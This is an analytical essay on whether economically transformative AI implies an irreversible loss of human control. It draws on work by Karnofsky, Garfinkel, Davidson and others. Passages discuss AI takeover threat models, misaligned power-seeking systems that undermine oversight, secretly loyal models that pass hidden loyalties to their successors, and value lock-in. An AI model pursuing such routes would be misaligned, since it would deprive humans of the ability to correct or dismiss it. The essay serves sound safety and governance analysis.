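# Whether economically transformative AI implies irreversible loss of human control

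## Transformative AI and the argument from it to lost control

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Funders, researchers and economists have used the term since 2016 when trying to predict how advanced AI will affect society. The term often introduces a warning that AI will change the economy as much as steam and factories did, and that humans are therefore liable to lose control of their future permanently. This argument needs a further premise to connect the size of the change to the loss of control, because humans went on running their societies through past transformations that were also enormous. People who worry about AI disagree a good deal about what that premise is.

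### What the term covers

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy). To work out which causes mattered most, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first asked which developments in history had mattered most, and thought of farming and industry. On the first and rougher of Karnofsky's two definitions, AI is therefore transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

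That leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems become able to do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale. They need only be able to do it alone. Human scientists might still work with them and make progress faster.
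- AI systems become able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advances so far that it drives such a transition itself.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. For example, the law might forbid the use of machines able to do half the world's paid work, and the wage criterion would then be met without a transition.

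Both definitions concern a system's effects or its capacity to produce them. Neither specifies what goals the system has, whether it acts on its own initiative, or whether people can overrule it. The word "unaided" comes closest, but it refers to how much help the system needs with the work, not to who assigned the work or who may stop it. A laboratory of automated chemists that takes its research programme from a health ministry could qualify. So could a surveillance apparatus run entirely by human police officers, in which case humans would be in control, though perhaps only a few of them.

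The scale of transformative AI is easy to underestimate. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. The Industrial Revolution, which sets the bar for "transformative", stands out on this chart because it made humans more powerful.

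### Why not say superintelligence?

In 2016, Karnofsky wanted a less restrictive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", which were both already in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain, and artificial general intelligence meant a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did while remaining poor at most other things, and its benefits and risks might differ from those of a superintelligence. The term "transformative AI" also suited forecasting because it allowed for many paths to a transformation, some of which do not require copying most of what a human brain does. The research group Convergence Analysis later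 chose the term for similar reasons, because it focuses on social impact, and treated whether such AI would be an agent as a separate question.

"Transformative AI" covers many kinds of system, and arguments about superintelligence may not apply to all of them. Karnofsky, who coined the term, did not think that the danger followed from the definition. In a companion post ten years ago, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he expected the consequences of AI progress to be good by and large, and wrote that a globally catastrophic accident "only makes sense for certain kinds of AI". He treated misuse and accidents as separate dangers with different causes. He judged economic upheaval, including lost jobs and inequality, less likely than either to become a global catastrophe, since it would probably develop gradually and leave room to respond.

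A later definition of transformative AI requires irreversible change, but that change need not be a loss of human control. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found the existing definitions ambiguous and proposed three levels. AI is narrowly transformative if it changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; transformative if it changes most of life, as electricity did; and radically transformative if it matches the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is the level Karnofsky had in mind. Every level requires "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could reverse even with the will, knowledge and resources. A permanent loss of control would qualify, but so would changes that leave humans in charge, such as whole societies' dependence on electricity or the effect of nuclear weapons on the calculations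 of great powers. Nobody could now abolish electricity without a catastrophic loss of life, yet humans still regulate it, tax it and decide where to build the pylons.

### Growth as a stand-in

"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" is hard to forecast because nobody can say beforehand exactly what would count. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, gave it a numerical definition. World economic growth became roughly ten times faster during the Industrial Revolution, so AI would be comparable if it multiplied growth by ten again, from 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent. An economy growing at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 23 years at 3 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, called the faster pace "explosive growth".

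Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reasoned that strong grounds for expecting annual growth of about 3 percent until 2100 would rule out explosive growth, and therefore transformative AI in Cotra's sense, but did not find such grounds. On the theory Davidson favours, for most of history more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that could replace human researchers and workers might restore it, since an economy can build more of them as it grows. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain.

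The quantities in such a model are output, capital, labour and technology, and no variable represents who decides what the output is for. With the same investment and research, the growth curve would look the same whether an elected government, a junta or the machines themselves were in charge.

Faster growth and the loss of human control may come in different decades. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, written when Cotra's measure had become more or less standard, argues that we should watch for the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come years before growth speeds up or years after. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories, displacing established firms and running AI more cheaply than the workers it replaces. Becoming the power behind a political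 faction might take only a single system that costs a million dollars a day. Kokotajlo takes the danger very seriously and does not mean this as reassurance. But if humans could lose control in an economy growing at 3 percent, then 30 percent growth is not the cause of that loss.

The term has since been used more loosely. Karnofsky's later summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes, defines it only as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, a gain that explosive growth would produce in little more than a year. Economists who have adopted the term tend to treat the consequences of transformative AI separately. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists economic growth,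 decision-making power and safety risks as three of its nine challenges.

### The bare argument and three ways to read it

Without any supporting premises, the argument has two lines:

1. AI will transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. Therefore humans will probably lose control for good.

Losing control here means that humans can no longer decide or correct the main course of society. The loss is irreversible when humans could not undo it later even if nearly all of them wanted to.

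Careful writers seldom reduce the argument to two lines, but a hurried reader may take away only that short version. For example, *A personal letter on transformative AI*, from spring 2026, explains to friends and family what Rosenfeld's team at Coefficient Giving thinks about. It moves within a sentence from AI that can do practically everything humans do to whether humanity can stay "in the driver's seat at all". The letter later gives its reasons for concern: misuse by people, extreme concentration of power, and takeover by AI systems with goals of their own. Each has its own mechanism, and Rosenfeld guesses that humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst of them.

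The claim that transformative AI leads to lost control could mean three different things. Let T be a transformation of this size and L an irreversible loss of control. The claim might be that T entails L, so that T cannot happen without L. It might be that T makes L likely, with P(L | T), the probability of L given T, above one half. Or it might be only that T makes L more likely, so that P(L | T) is greater than P(L).

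One thing can greatly raise the chance of another without entailing it or making it more likely than not. Most lifelong smokers never get lung cancer, for example, but smoking raises the chance of it many times over, which is reason enough not to smoke.

T does not entail L, because we can coherently describe a case where T is true and L is false. Suppose that AI systems carry out most research in medicine, materials and energy, and that world output doubles every three years. Legislatures set the research budgets, courts hear complaints, regulators withdraw bad products, and engineers shut down and retrain any system that misbehaves. In this case the economy has clearly changed as much as it did in the nineteenth century, and humans have kept control.

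The story doesn't establish how probable it is. A critic may find it naive, perhaps because competing firms and states would strip the regulators of their powers one by one. The critic could be right, but this claim about competition goes beyond the claim that AI will transform the economy, and it would need its own evidence.

The second line of the argument contains the word "probably", so it is most naturally read as claiming that transformation makes the loss likely. Much of the support offered for it shows only that transformation makes the loss likelier than before. If transformative AI raised the chance of permanently losing control from one in a thousand to one in fifty, to use invented numbers, the loss would be twenty times as likely but still improbable. A one-in-fifty chance might nonetheless justify an enormous effort at prevention, and Karnofsky argued for funding the field in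 this spirit, as a bet on low-probability outcomes with very high stakes. The weaker claim can therefore justify action without showing that humans will probably lose control.

### The Englishman in 1780

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made the best-known objection to reasoning from the size of AI's impact alone in a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* He was speaking to effective altruists, who try to work out where money and careers do the most good, about what he called the "AI is a big deal" argument. It holds that the long-run future matters most, that technology will make that future very different, that AI stands out among technologies, and that working on AI therefore gives a person leverage over the future. Garfinkel accepted most of the premises but denied that the conclusion follows.

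Garfinkel's example is an Englishman in 1780 who somehow knows that industry is about to remake the world and wants it to go well. It is hard to name anything he could have done that would have had a lasting and foreseeable effect on the present day. The same is true of people who lived in the early days of the wheel, steel or electricity. Leverage, in Garfinkel's sense, requires an outcome that could go either way and will then last, for foreseeable good or ill. Importance may be necessary for leverage, but it is not sufficient. In a later interview, published with a transcript as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel suggested that the Englishman might have spread inventions faster or favoured one country's lead over another's. Yet England's dominance had faded within two hundred years anyway.

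Garfinkel was criticizing a claim about which problems to work on, which differs from the claim that humans will lose control, but his objection applies to both. Showing that an effect will be huge does not show that anyone can steer it or that it will end badly.

Humans had some control over industrialisation even if nobody could steer its long-term course. An Englishman of the time could not foresee the year 2000, but his society could pass a law about factories, see how it worked and change it. A loss of control to AI would take away this ability to make and revise laws, so it would not simply be industrialisation again with higher stakes. No argument about leverage shows that AI will cause such a loss.

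Garfinkel thought a better case would argue that AI might cause war or collapse, lock in particular decisions for a very long time, or cause accidents too large to recover from. In 2018 he found the published versions of all three arguments inconclusive and thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely any time soon, though he still considered the field among the more promising ones to work in. People have written much more since then, so his verdict on the literature is dated, but his logical point still holds.

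### The premises that would close the gap

What people add to the bare argument has changed over time. Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced how Bostrom's *Superintelligence* joined a failure to give AI the right goals to a sudden jump in one system's abilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later dropped the sudden jump and kept the worry about goals. Others dropped the goals as well and wrote about misuse, great-power war or competition that wears human values away. Five premises cover most of what these arguments need:

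- Human labour is no longer needed, and people lose the influence that came with being needed. The wage criterion in Karnofsky's detailed definition goes part of the way, but work worth half the world's wages is not all work, and influence has sources other than work.
- The AI systems are agents, which choose and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Some of the systems that would count as transformative fit this description and others would not.
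- The systems are misaligned, pursuing something other than what their developers or users intend, and they seek power because power helps. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this argument under the name of the Problem of Power-Seeking, and it holds only "under certain assumptions".
- The change comes too fast for people to notice mistakes and put them right. Cotra's growth measure has speed built into it, but it is the speed of output, and institutions might keep up with fast growth or fail to keep up with slow growth.
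- The loss is permanent. A society can lose its grip on events for a generation and recover it, so this needs an argument even where the other four hold.

No route to lost control needs every premise on the list. A takeover by AI systems requires agents with goals that conflict with human ones, and could happen while most people still had jobs. If humans instead lost influence gradually as machines replaced them, the main cause would be the end of dependence on human labour, and no system would have to plan anything. Permanence is the only premise every route needs, because the conclusion is that the loss is irreversible. Refuting the premise about misalignment therefore rules out one route but leaves others open. Someone who establishes that premise still has to show that the systems could act on their goals and that nobody could stop them in time.

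## What irreversible loss of control would be

Writers who warn of losing control to AI seldom explain what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that even authors who discuss the subject at length do not first establish what people would be losing. Four different things go by the name:

- Humans make the decisions.
- Outcomes follow what humans want, whoever makes the decisions.
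- Humans can correct what they dislike. They can notice a bad result, remove whoever or whatever is producing it, and try something else.
- Humanity steers its own course, choosing a long-run future and bringing it about.

People can hand over decisions and still be able to correct whoever makes them. A taxi passenger makes almost none of the driving decisions, but she arrives where she wants to go and can get out at any corner. If the doors lock and the driver ignores her, she may still arrive at the right address. But she has lost the ability to correct the driver, and she might notice this only if she changed her mind about where to go.

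Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. The clause about foregone conclusions excludes outcomes that would happen anyway. Someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Similarly, people whose machines gave them good lives would not be in control if the machines would have done the same whatever anyone asked for. To stay in control, on this account, people must be able to set goals and change them later. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough power and flexibility to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit the overall one.

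Humanity may never have deliberately steered its course. People did not collectively choose farming, and Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that the shift to it was so slow that those living through it probably did not know it was happening. Some writers conclude that humans cannot lose control to AI because they never had it, a view that Chin and colleagues trace to Lee (2021). This is a good objection to the claim that humanity will stop steering, but it does not apply to the ability to correct mistakes, which people plainly have. Governments banned leaded petrol after decades of use, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol is perhaps the closest the world has come to deliberate steering, and it too was a correction. Even if people have never steered, AI could take away their chance of ever learning to.

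Of the four, the ability to correct matters most to whether a loss of control could be irreversible, because a society that still has it can take back decisions it has delegated and fix outcomes it dislikes.

### Official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international panel of experts, defines loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said there would be "no clear path to regaining control". The older wording depends on what people can see at the time. In early 1989 East Germans had no clear path to removing their government, but it had fallen by the end of the year.

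The newer wording concerns what recovery would take, but it covers two very different situations, one where regaining control is extremely costly and one where it is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident-response scheme on this distinction. People might still regain control in the first situation, so the loss is irreversible only in the second. Even then, humans need not die out. They might live on in a dystopia, or at the margins of a world that others run.

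Regulators also use "loss of control" for smaller events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company that could not shut down one model for a weekend would meet this description. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on in the AI literature or other safety-critical industries.

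All these definitions concern control of AI systems, which is different from control of a society. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of society, without showing how. A bank could lose control of a trading program while voters remained in charge of the country. People could also lose control of their society even if every AI system in it did exactly what its owner wanted.

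The definitions also differ on whether to include *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their control wears away. The 2026 report's chapter on the subject deals with *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and sets aside the passive kind in a footnote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both, and adds that people might deliberately cause the loss by releasing highly autonomous systems.

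### Four possible futures

Suppose that AI has transformed the economy, and consider four ways of governing the result.

- A dismissible AI government: citizens have voted to let AI systems set taxes, run hospitals and draft laws. The systems do it well, and a simple majority can remove them.
- An undismissible AI government: the systems and the good results are the same, but no vote, court or strike can remove them.
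- Rule by a few: a few hundred people command AI systems that do whatever they say, and through those systems they rule everyone else.
- Rich bystanders: everyone has a fine house and an excellent doctor, but AI-run firms and agencies settle all the large questions, and nothing that humans do makes much difference.

| Future | Do humans decide? | Do outcomes follow human wishes? | Can humans correct? | Who loses control, and to whom? |
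|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible AI government | Only whether to keep it | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| Undismissible AI government | No | Yes, as long as it stays good | No | Everyone, to the AI systems |
| Rule by a few | A few do | The wishes of the few | Only the few can | Most humans, to a few humans |
| Rich bystanders | Only in private life | In material comfort, perhaps in little else | No | Nearly everyone, to no one in particular |

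The dismissible government takes most decisions out of human hands, but voters made the arrangement and can end it. Democracies already do something similar. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares AI government with central banks and constitutional courts, whose members answer to no electorate. Such delegation works because legislatures or voters can monitor these bodies, judge their results and take the power back. Ordinary people do not have to follow a central bank's reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can judge from its record alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, does not count dependence or temporary delegation as disempowerment.

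The power to dismiss AI systems may stay in the constitution after people have lost the ability to use it. Rost points out that a much more capable AI would understand the people who appointed it far better than they understood the AI. Voters deciding whether to dismiss the systems might be relying on those same systems for statistics, legal advice and forecasts of the consequences. After fifty years there might be nobody left who knew how to run a hospital. Rost therefore requires that using an override not take abilities its holders lack. This is demanding, but a country could try to meet it by having rival AI systems audit the government and by keeping trained human staff in reserve, much as airline pilots still practise landing by hand.

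If nobody works to keep a government dismissible, it could become impossible to dismiss without any change in the law. In 2018, Garfinkel granted that people might keep handing responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. He thought this fairly plausible over a very long period.

### Is good government that nobody can remove a loss?

Philosophers disagree about the undismissible government, because its subjects get everything they want except the power to end it. In the republican tradition of political thought, lacking that power is enough to make them unfree. Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known living exponent, defines freedom as the absence of anyone's capacity to interfere arbitrarily, whether or not they use it, so a slave is unfree even under a kind master. Rost applies this to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent governor would dominate people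 who had no effective way to contest what it did. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues more generally that freedom takes more than living unimpeded. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and treats the loss of autonomy as an existential risk in itself, noting that defenders of slavery cited slaves' contentment as a reason not to free them.

Other philosophers understand freedom as non-interference. On their view, a government that leaves people alone takes little from them, however secure its position. More control is also not always better. Nyholm (2022), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, argues that self-control is usually good but control over others may be slavery, so some forms of control over AI may also be bad.

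By Chin and colleagues' own definition, how much control people kept would depend on whether the government went on responding as they changed their minds. If it did, they could still set goals and reliably achieve them, except for the goal of removing the government. If it instead held them to the wishes of the generation that installed it, they could no longer reset their goals.

A more practical argument, which does not depend on any theory of freedom, is that people keep the power to dismiss a government partly because they may have been wrong about it. Giving up the power to dismiss AI systems is safe only if they understood human wishes correctly at the start, never drift from them, and handle every unforeseen situation well. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians on similar grounds, because no identifiable group has shown the knowledge and virtue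 the job requires. Rost notes that a superintelligent system might have the knowledge. It is still hard to see what evidence could justify trusting anyone's virtue forever.

Even if the voters who installed the government agreed to everything, their consent does not settle the matter either, because their grandchildren did not agree. Societies do bind later generations to some extent. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish its guarantee of human dignity. But Germans could still replace the whole constitution if they were determined to, whereas people under a government they cannot dismiss would have no such way out.

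It is therefore an irreversible loss of control, even if it turns out to be pleasant. Someone might reasonably prefer it to a badly run democracy. That would be an argument for accepting the loss, but telling people only that the AI is aligned does not give them that argument.

### Losing control to other people

In the future where a few people rule, every AI system obeys someone, so the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not apply. Yet for almost everyone alive, the result is much the same as an AI takeover, because they can neither decide the course of their society nor correct it. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Saying that "humanity" has control in this case would hide the fact that only a few people do. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the computer scientist who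 chairs the safety report, he says that the use of AI to entrench monopolies or politicians gets less attention than it deserves.

If a small group used AI to take control, the loss could be irreversible in the sense that matters even though the group could reverse it at any time, because nearly everyone else might want to reverse it and be unable to. Preventing this also requires different work, because making AI systems reliably obedient helps prevent a takeover by the systems themselves but not by the people they obey.

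Tom Davidson, who also wrote the report on explosive growth, examined how such a group might come to power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Anyone attempting a coup has so far needed many other people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could change this:

- Openly loyal systems: a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that leader alone.
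- Secretly loyal systems: someone inside an AI company trains models to serve that person while they appear to serve everybody. If those models help to build their successors, the hidden loyalty can pass down to them, and eventually into the armed forces that buy them.
- Exclusive access: a company or a government office gains sole use of AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking, and uses it before anyone else has a defence.

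All three routes require AI far more capable than a good chatbot, and the first requires a state to automate much of its army and civil service. None of them requires misaligned AI. The report's remedies include training systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and spreading access to the strongest capabilities among several parties. Training AI to refuse is in some tension with the idea that safe AI does as it is told. An automated army that refused unlawful orders would be a check on a would-be dictator, but its commander would not fully control it, and a great deal would depend on who decides what is lawful.

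### Rich and without influence

Adam Bales, in work that Chin and colleagues describe, separates three ways in which AI systems might disempower people: they might exercise power over humans, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the main part in determining humanity's future. Bales calls the last of these disenfranchisement, and it can happen to people who live comfortably and take orders from no one. This disempowerment is relative, since humans have lost their share of influence but can still meet their needs. Control may not have passed to anyone in particular, because large numbers of AI-run organisations could compete with one another without any of them being able to direct the whole.

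Although most people already have almost no influence individually, they can have power collectively. One voter in an electorate of a hundred million will probably never decide a national election, but the electorate does decide it, and workers who strike together can stop a railway that none of them could stop alone. The bystanders have lost this collective power, so even a unanimous vote among them would have no effect.

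*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. People who had lost influence but could still retrain, seize the power stations or win over some of the AI-run organisations would be in a bad position that might still end.

### An irreversible change is not an irreversible loss

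Nobody could undo industrialisation, because the world's population is far too large to feed itself with the farming methods of 1750. But the change ruled out only one option, which was to go on living as before, and left many others open. Industrial countries have since been monarchies, democracies and communist dictatorships, and several have moved between all three.

People would have irreversibly lost control if they no longer had any way to move from their present condition to another that nearly all of them preferred, whether or not that meant going back to an earlier one. A country that depended completely on AI could still be in control if it could change what the AI did, while a country that used AI only in its army might not be in control if it couldn't.

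Evidence of dependence on AI is easily mistaken for evidence of lost control. If a group of hospitals cannot go back to working without AI, that shows dependence. Showing a loss of control would require evidence that the hospitals could not change their AI system's instructions, overrule it or switch to a different one.

### What could make a loss permanent

Human extinction would by itself make the loss of control irreversible. If people survive, the loss can be permanent only if something prevents them from regaining control for as long as they exist. Three developments might help prevent that recovery, and they remove different obstacles to making the loss permanent.

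An AI economy that could sustain itself would make a loss of control harder to reverse. Today's AI depends on human miners, electricians and chip engineers, and if enough of them stopped work, the machines would eventually stop too. People would lose this leverage if robots mined the ore, built the chips and repaired the power stations. If the AI systems then stopped obeying, or obeyed only a few people, everyone else could no longer stop them by refusing to work. Self-sufficiency alone would not make recovery impossible, though, because a self-sustaining AI economy could still be obedient.

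Automated police and armies could also make a loss of control irreversible. Regimes often fall when their own forces will not defend them. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined the coup leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Machines would not refuse such orders out of loyalty to relatives who oppose the government. However, an army that obeys whoever holds the command codes will also obey a rival who steals them, so automation might make palace coups easier while making popular revolts harder. The population would gain little from a coup that only replaced one ruler with another.

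The remaining obstacle is that rulers die and their successors want other things. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that software could remove this obstacle. *What is lock in* collects definitions of *lock-in*. Under one, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel's narrower definition there requires that a single decision-making agency govern at the highest level and that its values never change.

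*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a human institution cannot keep its goals fixed, because its people age, disagree and reinterpret their instructions. An institution run by artificial general intelligence could store a detailed specification of its goals as data, keep many copies in different places, and compare them to repair any errors. It could replace AI systems that began to drift with fresh copies of the original. The same systems could do the institution's work and guard it, so there would be no disaffected staff to rebel. The remaining threats would be natural disasters, which it could prepare for, and outside enemies. If most of the world's economic and military powers had set up the institution and armed it, no outside enemy would be strong enough to threaten it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

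This argument is about whether lock-in would be feasible, not whether it is likely. It depends heavily on the condition about outside enemies. An institution with serious rivals has to keep upgrading its AI to keep up with them, and each upgrade could change the AI's goals or give somebody a chance to tamper with them. Permanent lock-in therefore seems to require dominance over the whole world first, and the ability to copy software does not explain how anyone would achieve that.

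Humans could also stay out of power even if no goals were locked in. In the world of rich bystanders, the AI-run organisations might rise, fall and change their aims every year. People would remain excluded, even if no ruler had planned it, because they would have no work to withhold and no force to use.

### How often lost control has come back

History gives some reason to doubt that any loss of control would last. Garfinkel thinks long-term lock-in is rare, especially where anyone could have foreseen what would turn out good or bad, and that the major religions are probably the most prominent exceptions. Ancient Egypt was a dominant power for thousands of years but has little influence now. Institutions that do survive still change. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel guessed that the framers of the American constitution would be pleased that the separation of powers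 has survived but horrified by how strong the presidency has become.

People have also regained control that must have seemed lost for good. Algeria became independent in 1962 after 132 years under France, and more than eighty colonies have become independent since 1945. Portugal's dictatorship lasted almost half a century before its own army officers overthrew it in 1974. After Franco died in 1975, the king he had chosen to succeed him helped dismantle the regime in Spain. The Nazi government fell to foreign armies. Even very firm control over a society has tended to weaken, but this is not a reason for complacency, since millions of people lived and died before it did.

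However, AI might remove each of these causes: a ruler's death, soldiers who change sides, subjects whose cooperation the rulers need, and rival states. So although the record is strong evidence about regimes made of people, it is weaker evidence about a regime that needs hardly any.

How much weaker depends on how many of these causes disappear. Garfinkel remarks that states seem to have "some sort of half-life". If a regime has a half-life of H years, its chance of surviving t years is (1/2)^(t/H). With a half-life of 100 years, it has about one chance in a thousand of lasting a thousand years. Suppose that four independent causes contribute equally to the risk of collapse, and that AI eliminates three of them. The half-life rises to only 400 years, and the chance of lasting a thousand years to about 18 percent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would have to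 cut its original annual risk of collapse ten-thousandfold. That would require eliminating nearly every cause of collapse, so neither loyal robot soldiers nor an immortal ruler would be enough alone.

Assuming a constant risk may favour the skeptic too much, because a regime that survives its first century can use that time to remove threats, and one that rules the whole world has no neighbours to invade it. Garfinkel himself conceded that values written into code could be much harder to change than traditional institutions. He was less sure that this would make any decision taken today permanent, especially if the handover to machines were gradual.

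His point about rarity also applies more to some losses than others. He was looking for outcomes that people could have foreseen and influenced, because he wanted to know where effort would be worthwhile. A permanent loss of control would not have to be foreseeable or intended, and history has more examples of permanent changes that nobody intended. Hundreds of languages have disappeared without anybody deciding to end them. The colonies that gained independence were mostly those where the colonised were still the great majority. In North America and Australia, where settlers came to outnumber them, indigenous peoples have not regained control of most of their land.

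## What past economic transformations did to human control

Karnofsky compared transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and humans still ran their own societies after both. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, picks the same two revolutions as the closest analogues to a period in which AI supplants human labour in most domains. These precedents therefore give some reason to doubt that a huge economic change must end human control. How reassuring they are depends on which people held power afterwards and why no machine ever took it from them.

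### Six measures of human power

The six measures that Muehlhauser charted to show the scale of such a change run from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, gives the estimates behind them:

| Measure | Before industry | Afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars | About 90 to 200 until 1800 | 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 | Very rough for early centuries |
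| Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years, with swings of about 5 | About 36 years above the old peak by 2000 | The early line is a guess at a slow rise |
| Extreme poverty (under $1 a day) | Nearly everyone | A falling share for two centuries | Proper estimates begin in 1820 |
| Energy capture per person | A very slow rise | A steep rise from just after 1800 | Leading regions of West and East only |
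| War-making capacity (the West in 2000 scores 250) | Under 0.2 points before 1600 | 250 points | Leading regions only, with wide margins of error |
| Share of people living in democracies | 0.69 percent in 1800 | A steep rise during the following two centuries | Ratings begin in 1800, and the chart puts earlier years at zero |

World income per person rose more than thirtyfold in two centuries. In the millennia before, it had done little more than double and fall back. Energy capture, meaning the food, fuel and raw materials that people take from their surroundings, is a rough guide to how much they can get done. In measuring well-being, Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, because a society that can drop bombs on the far side of the world within hours can also deliver medicine there. The historian Ian Morris, who devised the war-making score, notes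 that by 1966 one Soviet missile could carry more than thirty times the explosive power of all the bombs the United States dropped on Germany in the Second World War.

Five of the six measures concern what humans can do, and only the share living in democracies concerns who decides. Industrialisation would be the largest gain in control on record if control meant only the ability to get things done, because vaccines, railways and artificial fertiliser let people correct many things that their ancestors had to endure.

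Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the sudden bend in all six lines, but calls this assumption "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". No usable long-run figures exist for happiness or community life. The share of people who were not enslaved would probably be the best measure of political freedom, but Muehlhauser tried to estimate it and gave up. Slavery had largely died out in northern Europe by the late Middle Ages, while it flourished and perhaps grew in the Islamic world. Governments began to abolish it quickly only from about 1775, and Mauritania was the last to do so, in 1981. Muehlhauser changed his mind several times about whether a line for slavery would bend at the same point as the others.

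These weaknesses hardly affect the main finding, because the gains are so much larger than any earlier swing that it would hold even if the estimates were badly wrong. A more serious problem for the question of control is that most of the measures are averages over all humanity or figures for its most powerful regions, so they could show humanity becoming far more powerful even while a large part of it lost all say in what happened.

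### Which humans stayed in charge

Farming probably made the average person less free. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* notes that nomadic foragers tend to have no permanent chiefs, perhaps because people who keep moving camp cannot accumulate wealth. Settled societies tend to have ranks, rulers and sometimes slaves. Farming kept people in one place and fed many more of them, so settled life spread. Karnofsky guesses that three quarters of people lived in nomadic, fairly equal societies before about 10,000 BCE, and that the rate of violent death roughly doubled when people settled. He found no clear early benefit to the average person. Infants and children seem to have died about as often as before, and adults grew no taller.

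The evidence for all of this is thin, as Karnofsky acknowledges. The figure of three quarters is only the midpoint of a range from 50 to 100 percent. Foragers on the northwest coast of North America owned slaves without farming, so the cause may have been settled life rather than agriculture. If many ancient foragers were already settled, farming changed less than this account suggests. The nomadic bands also seem to have treated women badly.

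If the guess is roughly right, though, the Agricultural Revolution left control with humans but greatly reduced the number of people who held it. The effect lasted about five thousand years, during which most states were dictatorships of some kind. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) describes democracy as the exception in human history. Peasants under the pharaohs could not remove their rulers, and neither could peasants elsewhere for most of the time since.

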